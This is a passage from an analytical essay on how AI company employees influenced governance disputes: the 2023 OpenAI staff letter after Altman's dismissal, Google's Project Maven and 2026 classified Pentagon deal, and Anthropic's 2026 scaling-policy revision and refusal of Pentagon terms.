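At least two people who signed the staff letter partly shared the board's concerns about Altman. Murati had given Sutskever most of the screenshots in his memo. In 2026 she testified that Altman had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her and others (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Sutskever signed three days after voting to dismiss Altman. He told the court that he voted for the dismissal because of longstanding concerns about Altman's truthfulness, then supported Altman's return because otherwise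 "the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*, 2026).

These cases show that some people signed without trusting Altman. They are less clear examples of preference falsification, since someone who distrusts a chief executive can sincerely want him back if the alternative is the end of the company. Sutskever later called the board inexperienced, so he also seems to have agreed with at least some of the letter's criticism of it. As in conclusion-based voting, employees could only accept or reject the letter's conclusion, so the number of signatures did not show their disagreement about the reasons.

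### Enforcing a norm without believing in it

People can pressure others to sign as well as sign under pressure themselves. Li and Van den Steen (2019), in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, argue that people may apply such pressure even when they privately disagree with the cause.

Their argument starts from the preference for like-minded colleagues that Van den Steen had described. People cannot see one another's beliefs and have to judge by behaviour, so a member who disagrees has a reason to act like a believer. Believers also criticise or exclude people who break the norm. Because others can see who joins in, a secret doubter can appear more convincing by doing the same.

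In the extreme case, everyone enforces a norm that nobody believes in. Each member may even know that the believers have all left, but keep enforcing the norm because the others might not know. The members lack common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Li and Van den Steen think this extreme is unlikely in practice, but expect milder versions.

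In their model, such norms are more likely when people have a lot to lose from being excluded and following the norm is easy. Both conditions held at OpenAI, where jobs were unusually desirable and signing the letter took a moment. Microsoft's offer was not an easy way out for someone who refused to sign, since Altman would have been in charge there too. The model also suggests that people with less secure positions are more likely to comply, and OpenAI had many recent recruits because it was growing so fast.

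The model also predicts that people whose beliefs are already widely known have less reason to follow a norm for show, because they can no longer pass as believers. Sutskever had just helped to dismiss Altman, so his signature could not have persuaded many colleagues that he had supported Altman all along. This makes his explanation, that he feared the company's collapse, somewhat more believable, though he may also have wanted to repair his relationships.

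The paper is only semi-formal and concerns norms that last for years rather than a single weekend. Showing that its mechanism operated at OpenAI would require evidence that employees with private doubts urged others to sign.

### Evidence of pressure

McCauley and Toner, two of the directors who lost their seats, have described an atmosphere of pressure. McCauley testified that board members heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Toner said in a May 2024 interview that employees were afraid to go against Altman because they had seen him retaliate against people before, according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She also said staff had been led to believe that either Altman would return or the company would be destroyed.

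This evidence is second-hand, and both women have an interest in explaining why almost nobody took their side. The phone calls, if they happened, might have been ordinary persuasion by two men who thought the board had treated them unfairly. Toner's account of fear is more relevant to preference falsification, but we cannot tell from it how many of the 747 were afraid.

Employees' public posts at the time are no better as evidence. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the letter, wrote that everyone at OpenAI was united. People would have written this whether it was true or those who disagreed were keeping quiet.

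### Why people signed

Employees had at least five possible reasons to sign, and most of them favoured the same action.

In the letter, the signatories accused the board of undermining OpenAI's mission. Yet they threatened to move to Microsoft, where no non-profit board would have protected that mission. A signatory could still have believed that keeping the team together mattered more than the legal structure around it. *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023) reports that, before the crisis, some employees had seen Altman's commercial ambitions as a betrayal of the mission. Only about 23 people did not sign, so either there were very few such employees or some of them signed anyway.

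Loyalty to Altman best explains the first resignations. Pachocki and Sidor resigned before Microsoft had promised every employee a job, so they took a greater risk than those who signed the staff letter on Monday. Brockman's resignation is weaker evidence of loyalty, because the board had also demoted him. Even Pachocki and Sidor may have expected Altman to start a well-funded company that would hire them.

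Employees with no particular attachment to Altman could have signed the letter because they distrusted an unexplained decision. The board had dismissed a successful chief executive, replaced his successor two days later and given almost no reasons. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour either. To test how much this distrust mattered, the directors would have had to show employees the evidence and see whether support for the letter fell, which they did not do.

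Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares to Thrive Capital and possibly other investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) reported that the buyers had not yet paid and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. Employees who thought the sale was already lost had little to lose by threatening to leave for Microsoft and a great deal to gain if the board gave in, although actually leaving would not have rescued the sale. If money was the main motive, the employees with the most shares to sell should have signed earliest. Testing this would require knowing when each person signed and how many shares they had.

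Sutskever said under oath that he signed the staff letter because he feared the company would collapse. He also said he had not been worried about losing his shares at the time. His lawyer stopped him from saying what they had been worth, and by May 2026 they were worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. So we cannot rule out a financial motive even for the signatory whose reasons are best documented.

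The evidence shows that not everyone who signed the letter trusted Altman, though the few who resigned on the first day probably acted out of loyalty to him. It doesn't show whether a typical employee was concerned about the mission, money or the company's survival, because Altman's return would have addressed all three concerns.

### Did the staff overrule a good decision or correct a bad one?

On one reading, the directors were doing their job and people with a financial interest stopped them. Fortune (2026) reports that Toner testified there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She had earlier said that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. McCauley testified that the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what Altman told them. Without that trust, a board can do little to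 supervise its chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a non-profit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. Musk's lawyers had paid him to testify, but this part of his evidence is fairly uncontroversial.

OpenAI's structure was meant to let its directors resist pressure from investors. But the largest investor and employees with shares to sell succeeded in removing three of the four directors who had tried to resist. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience in safety.

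The other reading is that the directors made a serious decision badly and the staff put it right. Sutskever's own evidence supports much of this. He had relied on Murati for many of his claims and had not checked them with the people involved, although he had named several of those people in the memo as worth talking to. One claim was that Altman had been dishonest about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review. Sutskever admitted that he knew of this only second-hand, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He thought the board had rushed and that its legal advice had not been very good. Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city". ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that Altman told the court there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the board.

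The outside review partly supports both readings. After the settlement, Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, but not the full report. According to the summary, the lawyers found that trust between the board and Altman had broken down, and that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also found that the board had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the settlement that restored Altman, which is a reason for some caution about the review, although Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

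The two sides also disagreed about what the mission required. At a meeting after the dismissal, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Her answer is defensible, because the mission concerned humanity and did not guarantee the company's survival. It also did the board a lot of damage, because employees cited it in their letter as a reason the directors should resign. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but thought she was definitely wrong in this case.

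The board probably had real grounds for concern about Altman but handled his dismissal poorly. Employees had watched the events all weekend and could judge the handling well, but most could not judge the board's concerns because the directors had shown them none of the evidence. The staff may therefore have corrected a bad process, but they could hardly have corrected a mistaken judgment about Altman's honesty, and the directors were largely to blame for that.

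### An elected director or a works council

Employees decisively influenced this dispute without having any formal role in it. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist proposes giving them one. He argues that leading AI researchers are so scarce that they have more power over their employers than other technology workers do, and that they should use it to obtain lasting rights. Staff could elect a representative to the company's board, or form a works council, an elected body that executives must consult. He suggests that a board's discussion about firing a chief executive might go differently if a staff representative took part.

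In November 2023 an elected director would have been most useful as a source of information. The four directors badly misjudged how employees would react, and someone who spoke to staff every day could have warned them. They might also have asked why nobody had interviewed the witnesses named in the memo, or insisted that the board prepare a proper explanation before the announcement.

But the directors might have excluded an elected colleague from their discussions. They kept the discussions from Altman and Brockman because they feared Altman would stop them, and they would have worried that a staff representative would leak the plan. A representative who was included would have had to hide the plan from the staff who had elected them.

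One extra vote would not have changed the result either, because four directors out of seven would still have been a majority. A larger share of staff seats could have changed it. German law, for example, gives employees a third of the supervisory board seats at most companies with 500 to 2,000 workers. On a nine-member board with three staff directors, the four could have lost five to four if the staff directors had sided with Altman and Brockman.

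Whether that would have been an improvement depends on whose interests the staff directors served. The Brookings article assumes that employees have less incentive than leaders to maximise the value of the company's stock, which is doubtful at a company whose employees were about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation. OpenAI's founders had created a non-profit board partly to keep financial interests from controlling the mission, and elected staff directors could have represented those interests on the board. A legal duty to the mission would have helped somewhat, but directors seeking re-election would still have had to consider the value of their voters' shares.

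A works council would probably have suited this case better. Even without knowing about the dismissal in advance, it could have demanded the board's reasons on behalf of the staff over the weekend, perhaps by asking for a few of its members to read the memo in confidence. It could then have held a secret ballot with separate questions on whether Altman should return, whether the directors should resign, and whether the voter would really leave. Without a public list of names, employees would have had much less reason to follow their colleagues or hide their doubts. A 97% vote for Altman in such a ballot would have been far stronger evidence that the staff wanted him back, though it still would not have shown how many voted for him to protect the value of their shares.

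## Google and military AI, 2018 to 2026

Google employees protested against the company's work for the American military in 2018 and again in 2026. After the first protest, management gave up the contract employees objected to, but in 2026 it signed one with much broader terms. OpenAI's staff letter of 2023 was a single event, but Google had two similar disputes, so we can compare them and ask why employees got their way only in the first.

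### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Google won a contract in September 2017 and tried to hide its involvement by working through another company, according to The Intercept (2018). Reporters revealed the contract in March 2018. By 4 April, more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a protest letter, as Shane and Wakabayashi reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (2018). They asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology", according to Fortune (2018). The letter eventually passed 4,000 signatures, and about a dozen employees resigned.

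On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would finish the 18-month contract in March 2019 and not renew it (Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018)). She said the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). So her stated reason was the harm to the company, and she did not say that the protesters were right.

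Google gave up fairly little money by leaving Maven. Executives had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million. Engadget's *Google's military AI drone program may be more lucrative than it said* (2018) describes leaked emails in which Google's defence sales team put the company's share at $15 million over 18 months and expected it to grow to as much as $250 million a year. Even that would have been only about 0.2% of parent company Alphabet's $111 billion revenue in 2017, though Maven might also have helped Google win larger Pentagon contracts.

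A few days after Greene's announcement, Google published its AI principles. Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. But it said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. It also said it would consider whether a project involved supplying a general-purpose tool or building a custom one.

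This was less than the staff had asked for, and Maven continued without Google. In early 2019 a Google executive told employees that another company would take over the work and use Google's ordinary cloud service for part of it, according to The Intercept (2019). The protest therefore affected Google's conduct much more than the Pentagon's capabilities.

### The 2026 agreement

Google returned to defence work gradually. It won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022. On 4 February 2025 it removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" (The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*). By March 2026 its Gemini models were available to three million Pentagon staff on unclassified systems.

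Google then signed an agreement allowing its AI to be used in classified military work, at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). On the same day, more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse it (AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026)). They argued that Google could not monitor how the military used its models on classified networks, so refusing all such work was the only reliable safeguard. Management had almost certainly decided before it received the letter, though staff had been raising similar objections since February.

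Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) gives the main terms. The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", and Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Both sides agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful decisions about its use. Google therefore has little power to enforce the stated intention on surveillance and weapons.

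| | Project Maven | 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What Google supplied | AI to analyse drone footage | Access to its Gemini models on classified networks |
| Value to Google | $15 million over 18 months, with hopes of $250 million a year | Undisclosed; Google's 2025 Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million |
| Staff protest | Over 4,000 signatures and about a dozen resignations | About 1,000 signatures within a week and several resignations |
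| Alphabet's workforce | About 85,000 | Nearly 200,000 |
| Management's stated reason | The backlash had been bad for the company | The deal was a "responsible approach to supporting national security" |

Google did withdraw from other military work in February 2026, a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones. Google said it lacked the resources, but The Next Web, citing records that Bloomberg had seen, reports that it withdrew after an internal ethics review. Refusing to build a weapon's controls while selling access to a general model is consistent with the distinction Google drew in 2018. The Maven protest may therefore still have had some influence through the company's review process, even after Google dropped the pledge.

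### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In late February 2026, after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, organisers from outside the AI companies published an open letter for Google and OpenAI employees to sign. The signatories asked their leaders to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. They thought the Pentagon was telling each company that the other would give in, and wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026).

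Just over 200 people had signed the open letter by the evening of 26 February. The count soon passed 450, almost 400 of them from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. It later reached nearly 1,000. The organisers checked that every signatory worked at Google or OpenAI, but about half kept their names off the public list.

The letter was an attempt to create common knowledge. An engineer might oppose military work and suspect that many colleagues do too, but not know whether they would say so. A public, verified count reduces that doubt, and everyone can see that others have the same information. As with OpenAI's letter in 2023, it can also draw signatures from people who will sign only once enough others have. Anonymous signatures add to the count, but an engineer can't learn from them whether anyone on their own team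 agrees.

Whether such knowledge could have kept the two companies together depends on what each stood to gain. Suppose each choice has the following value to a company.

| | The rival refuses | The rival signs |
|---|---|---|
| The company refuses | 3 | 0 |
| The company signs | 2 | 1 |

A company that expects its rival to refuse does best by refusing too, so convincing evidence that the rival will refuse could be enough to stop the company from signing. But suppose that signing alone is worth 4, because the company would win all the work. Each company then does better by signing whatever its rival does, so knowing the rival's plans makes no difference. Only a binding commitment, or a penalty for signing, would stop both from signing.

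What happened next suggests that a lack of information was not the main obstacle. Elon Musk's company xAI had already agreed to classified work that week. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff on 27 February that the company would draw the same lines as Anthropic, and OpenAI then signed its own agreement, which it said protected those lines. The signatories had also shown only what some employees thought, so the leaders of each company still had no assurance about what the other's leaders would do.

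### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman compared leaving an organisation that is getting worse (exit) with objecting from within it (voice). Exit hurts the organisation but may leave managers unsure what is wrong. Members who stay and object explain the problem, though managers can ignore them more easily.

Managers take an objection more seriously if the person making it might leave. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Hirschman thought loyalty could help by keeping these people long enough to object. He also saw a danger in staying too long. Officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War, for example, told themselves they could do more good inside the government, while their colleagues learned to expect their objections and discount them.

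Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent months trying to influence Google's Pentagon deal from inside the company, then quit. He describes this in Transformer (Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*). He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms that Google could offer the Pentagon, and sent it to Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and was its chief executive at the time. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff. Relatively junior employees reviewed it first, but Turner never heard back from the senior staff. He learned from a group chat at 11:45 at night that Google had signed the deal.

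Turner also hoped that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, would threaten to resign if Google signed the contract. Dean had publicly opposed autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and more than 100 of Google's AI staff had written to him to ask for limits on both, according to The Decoder. At Turner's urging, Dean signed a court brief in support of Anthropic. Turner then had lunch with him, hoping he would make the threat. Turner believes Dean could have stopped the deal, but guesses that he never threatened to resign, because otherwise the contract would contain at least some binding limits.

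That guess assumes what Turner is trying to show, that a threat from Dean would have worked. Dean might have made one in private without success. Google might also have decided that losing him would be easier to manage than a fight with the government. Still, Turner's account makes it hard to blame the outcome on missing information. NASA's top officials did not know that engineers opposed the Challenger launch, whereas the leaders of Google's AI work knew about the objections and had a detailed alternative.

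Dean and Hassabis both pledged in 2018 not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner argues that people who made this pledge should now explain how staying at Google is consistent with it, say that they no longer hold it, or leave. He thinks that if they do nothing, nobody will believe their next commitment. The agreement does not clearly break the pledge, because its stated purpose excludes autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and the Pentagon says it has no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. But Google also gave up the means of checking, so Turner's request for an explanation seems reasonable.

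Turner left on 9 June, six weeks after the signing and too late to affect the contract, and did not join another AI company. His resignation might still influence later decisions, especially as several other employees also said publicly that they had resigned over the deal (Axios, *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).

### Belfield's two frameworks

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) offers two explanations for why Maven's opponents and other campaigners succeeded. One treats AI researchers as an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their field works, what counts as evidence and what policy should achieve. Such a group succeeds by persuading people. The other treats researchers as workers with bargaining power, who can harm an employer that refuses to agree with them and can withstand the dispute themselves. Their skills give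 them this power when replacements are hard to find.

Belfield drew on earlier research for five conditions for successful persuasion and five for successful bargaining. He judged that all five persuasion conditions and four of the bargaining conditions were favourable in the years up to 2019. The table applies his conditions to Google in 2018 and 2026.

| Condition | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Persuasion** | | |
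| The issue is prominent and uncertain | Yes: military AI was a new subject for most of the public | Partly: it was prominent but more familiar |
| The experts have access to decision-makers | Yes | Partly: Turner reached Hassabis, but Google did not tell staff about the negotiations |
| The experts can use good data, and their aims fit existing norms | Mostly: Google had long avoided most military work | Weaker: Google had dropped its pledges |
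| Decisions are at an early or technical stage | Yes: Google had no published AI principles | No: the Pentagon already used Gemini |
| The experts are credible and more united than their opponents | Fairly | Doubtful: several large companies had accepted the Pentagon's terms |
| **Bargaining** | | |
| The product makes a dispute costly for the employer | Yes: Google relied on consumers' goodwill | Partly: it still did, but the models already existed |
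| The structure of bargaining favours staff | No: few had a union, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements | No: organising inside Google was harder, though DeepMind staff were seeking union recognition |
| The work needs skills that are hard to replace | Yes | Yes for leading researchers, less so for many engineers |
| Demand for workers exceeds supply | Yes | Yes for leading researchers, doubtful for others |
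| Staff are committed to acting together | Fairly | Weaker, judging by signatures |

Conditions for persuasion worsened about as much as conditions for bargaining. Even if staff beliefs had not changed, staff would have found it harder to persuade anyone in 2026, because by then they were asking Google to reverse a policy it had followed for several years. Belfield had expected something like this, writing that the issue would become less new and the terms of debate more fixed, so the opportunity for influence might shrink.

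The product also affected what staff could achieve by refusing to work on it. According to press reports in June 2018, nine engineers had refused to build a security feature that Google needed for sensitive military contracts, and the company postponed the feature. In 2026 Google was giving the Pentagon access to a model it had already built for other customers. An engineer who objected could still have refused to adapt the model for classified networks, but could not withdraw the work already done on it.

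Belfield also suggested treating employees as a "veto player", someone whose agreement is necessary before things can change. This now looks too strong, because Google signed even though some staff objected, and most staff were never in a position to withhold their agreement.

### Did beliefs change less than bargaining power?

The argument that Google employees lost bargaining power rests partly on interviews. For *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) spoke to a former employee who had resigned over Maven. She said layoffs had weakened staff across the industry, and that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018. A current DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues did not know about the April letter or even the deal. Alphabet had also cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, which probably made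 the remaining staff feel easier to replace.

But leading AI researchers were, if anything, harder to replace than before. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, though Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of his team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). So the thousands who might sign a petition lost much more bargaining power than the few dozen people whose departure would do serious damage. Those few would use their bargaining power only if they cared enough about military AI to risk their positions.

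There is little direct evidence of what employees believed in either year. The share of Alphabet's workforce that signed fell from about 5% in 2018 to about 0.5% in 2026, which suggests a large fall in opposition. The comparison is rough, because the Maven letter had circulated for about two months and the 2026 letter had been public for only a week. Employees who never heard of the letter, or who feared that signing would hurt them, may also have opposed the deal.

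The 2018 protest is not good evidence of majority opinion either. In 2020 Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page published a survey of 160 American AI professionals for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Only about a quarter felt negative about working on Defense Department-funded projects, and the rest were positive or neutral in roughly equal numbers. Respondents were more willing to support humanitarian projects than battlefield ones. The sample was small and covered the whole industry rather than Google alone, but it suggests that Maven's opponents were probably a determined minority even when they won.

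Other research supports the view that employees can keep their objections but lack the power to act on them. In *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues collected ethical concerns, including concerns about military uses, from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees who worked in software. Many participants had been unable to resolve their concerns, because of their employers' incentives or because they could not risk losing their jobs. The participants described their own concerns and were not a representative sample, so the study is better evidence of what prevents people from resolving concerns than of how often this happens.

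Google's staff may also have changed through sorting. Alphabet had about 115,000 more employees in 2026 than in 2018, so more than half of its workforce must have joined after Maven. Some of Maven's strongest opponents had left, and recent recruits chose a company that already worked for the Pentagon. Average opposition to military work could therefore have fallen, just as average worry about risk may have fallen at OpenAI. In a small British survey from 2019 that Belfield cites, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought harmful, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

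On balance, most staff were clearly in a worse position to bargain in 2026 than in 2018. We cannot say whether their beliefs changed less than their bargaining position did, because nobody appears to have measured beliefs at Google in both years. Management's preferences are easier to compare. Google sought military work in 2017, hoping for rapid growth, and gave it up because of the backlash. This suggests that many of its leaders wanted such work all along and that the protest deterred them for a while.

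### Dismissals, politics and competitors

Fear of dismissal might explain some of the missing signatures. In April 2024 Google dismissed 28 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and more within days. About a third of those who signed the April 2026 letter asked to stay anonymous for fear of retaliation, according to The Next Web. However, most of the people Google dismissed in 2024 had occupied offices or supported those who did, which is much riskier than signing a letter.

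Competitors' willingness to take the work explains less of Google's decision than it seems to. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to similar terms by May 2026, so a refusal by Google would not have kept AI off classified networks. But withdrawing did not stop the work in 2018 either, when Google left Maven and another company took it over.

The political climate is a better explanation, because it made refusing riskier. Google left Maven without lasting punishment and won a share of a much larger Pentagon contract four years later. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused the same kind of terms, and ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Google's managers could see that they might lose far more than one contract by refusing.

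From the outside, it is hard to tell whether employees have lost bargaining power or refusing a contract has become more expensive. Suppose a company would lose $100 million by refusing a contract, and 60 employees will leave if it signs. If each costs $2 million to replace, signing costs $120 million, so the company refuses. If the cost of replacing each employee falls to $1 million, signing costs only $60 million, so the company signs. It would also sign if replacements still cost $2 million each but refusing would lose it another $50 million of government business. In both cases the employees' beliefs haven't changed, and an outsider sees only that the company no longer does what they want.

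Both changes probably mattered at Google. The threat of government retaliation seems more important, since Google went ahead while it was struggling to keep its best researchers. One test would be whether staff regain influence under an administration that does not punish refusals, even if the job market for engineers stays weak.

In May 2026, some DeepMind staff in Britain asked management to recognise two unions because they wanted to end the use of Google's AI by the American and Israeli militaries. The Communication Workers Union said that 98% of its members at DeepMind had voted for the bid (Fortune (2026)), though union members are more likely than their colleagues to support a union. Recognition would make it easier for staff to organise and give them some protection. But even if British law forced Google to recognise the unions, it would require bargaining only over pay, hours and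 holidays, so Google would not have to negotiate over military contracts unless it agreed to.

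## Anthropic in 2026: the pause pledge, the Pentagon and the draft federal bill

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and lost it as a customer. Google signed similar terms two months later. In the week of its refusal, Anthropic also dropped a pledge to pause development if it could not make its models safe. In October, the press revealed that Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft federal AI bill that critics thought far too weak.

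The same people led Anthropic throughout these eight months, and their beliefs about the danger of AI probably changed little. If those beliefs explain what the company did, they have to explain both a refusal that hurt the company and two decisions that loosened the constraints on it.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 required stronger safeguards as models became more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company accepting that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

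Anthropic still promises to delay, but in fewer cases. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies the promise to "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. The table compares what the old and new policies require when safeguards fall short.

| Situation | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No competitor is close | Pause | Delay for as long as Anthropic has a significant lead |
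| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic invokes an escape clause | No duty to delay, but Anthropic must publish its reasons for going ahead |

The escape clause made the old pledge weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency". From 2024 Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. The main change in 2026 was therefore that Anthropic now needs a special reason to stop, whereas before it needed one to go ahead. With several labs competing at the frontier, the last row of the table is the most likely to apply.

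Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the officer oversees. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the push for version 3.0 came from Holden Karnofsky, an adviser with no formal power to make the change. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he began arguing for it in February 2025 and led the drafting.

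Karnofsky thought the old policy would soon require Anthropic to protect its models against attacks by governments. He saw no way to do that within about two years without halting development, perhaps for years. He expected that if Anthropic stopped alone, it would look alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thought the pledge was distorting the company's judgment. Staff knew the company might have to pause if they found that a model had crossed the next danger threshold, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that none had, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls.

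In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. On biological weapons, for example, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. The other two reasons were that the political climate had turned against regulation and that one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training, according to Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge That Was Supposedly the Whole Point*.

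In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which no developer can safely slow down unless others do. Karnofsky, however, does not see the race as a coordination problem, because he thinks some close rivals would treat a pause as an opportunity. People inside the company could therefore support the new policy for different reasons.

Some employees knew about the change in advance. Karnofsky describes internal discussion about whether the new public safety goals would motivate people as strongly as the threat of a pause, and he collected comments on private previews. Staff who objected therefore had some chance to speak before the decision, though it is unclear how many did.

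The change was harder to reconcile with what employees had told outsiders. In the discussion below *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky could not recall hearing such promises, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the old policy had been clear about when the company would pause, and that whether the company might change the policy was a separate question. He supported the new version because the original plan had depended on regulation that now seemed very unlikely. Another commenter said Karnofsky had a financial conflict of interest because he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

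Critics mainly objected that a company cannot bind itself with a promise it is free to rewrite. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that a spokesperson had earlier rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could change the policy "at any time" and pointed to its formal process for revisions. Karnofsky also says the rewrite took a year of effort. But the changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July, some of them possibly minor.

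Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund were also worried at first. They thought the pledge had made it more embarrassing to release an unsafe model, and that other companies might now weaken their own policies. But they eventually decided it was better for Anthropic to admit the limits of what it would do than to leave in place a promise it would not honour.

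On 30 November 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The old pledge also covered training, so this is a smaller step than the company once promised. Still, its leaders were evidently willing to hold models back without a rule forcing them to.

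### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in the summer of 2025 to supply its Claude models to the military. The Pentagon then demanded terms that would have removed two of the company's limits, on domestic mass surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons. Amodei announced that Anthropic would not agree. He argued that mass surveillance of citizens was incompatible with democratic values and that current models were too unreliable to control weapons without human oversight.

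Before the outcome, the press reported that officials were threatening to cut Anthropic off, so the company's staff could follow the dispute. The staff's opinions are less well documented, since "We Will Not Be Divided" was a letter for employees of Google and OpenAI.

The strongest argument against Anthropic is that elected officials and courts, not a private supplier, should decide which lawful uses the military makes of AI. A government is entitled to choose a supplier with fewer conditions. It is much less clear that it should punish a company for declining to sell, as the Pentagon did when it ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, reports that in August a federal judge ruled the Pentagon's designation unlawful.

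Futurism found the timing of the new scaling policy suspicious, because Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause while the Pentagon contract was at risk. The connection is probably weak. The officials were objecting to two limits on how they could use Claude, which had little to do with the pledge. If the leaders had wanted to save the contract, the obvious concession was to give up those limits. Karnofsky had also been working on the policy change for a year.

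The refusal is better evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believed than any of their published statements, because it put revenue at risk. The contract itself was worth less than 5% of the company's annualised revenue in mid-2025, but the ban on contractors threatened other business. The best rival explanation is that the leaders were protecting their reputation with staff and customers. In that case, beliefs would still have shaped the decision, but they would have been the beliefs of staff and customers.

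### The leaked bill

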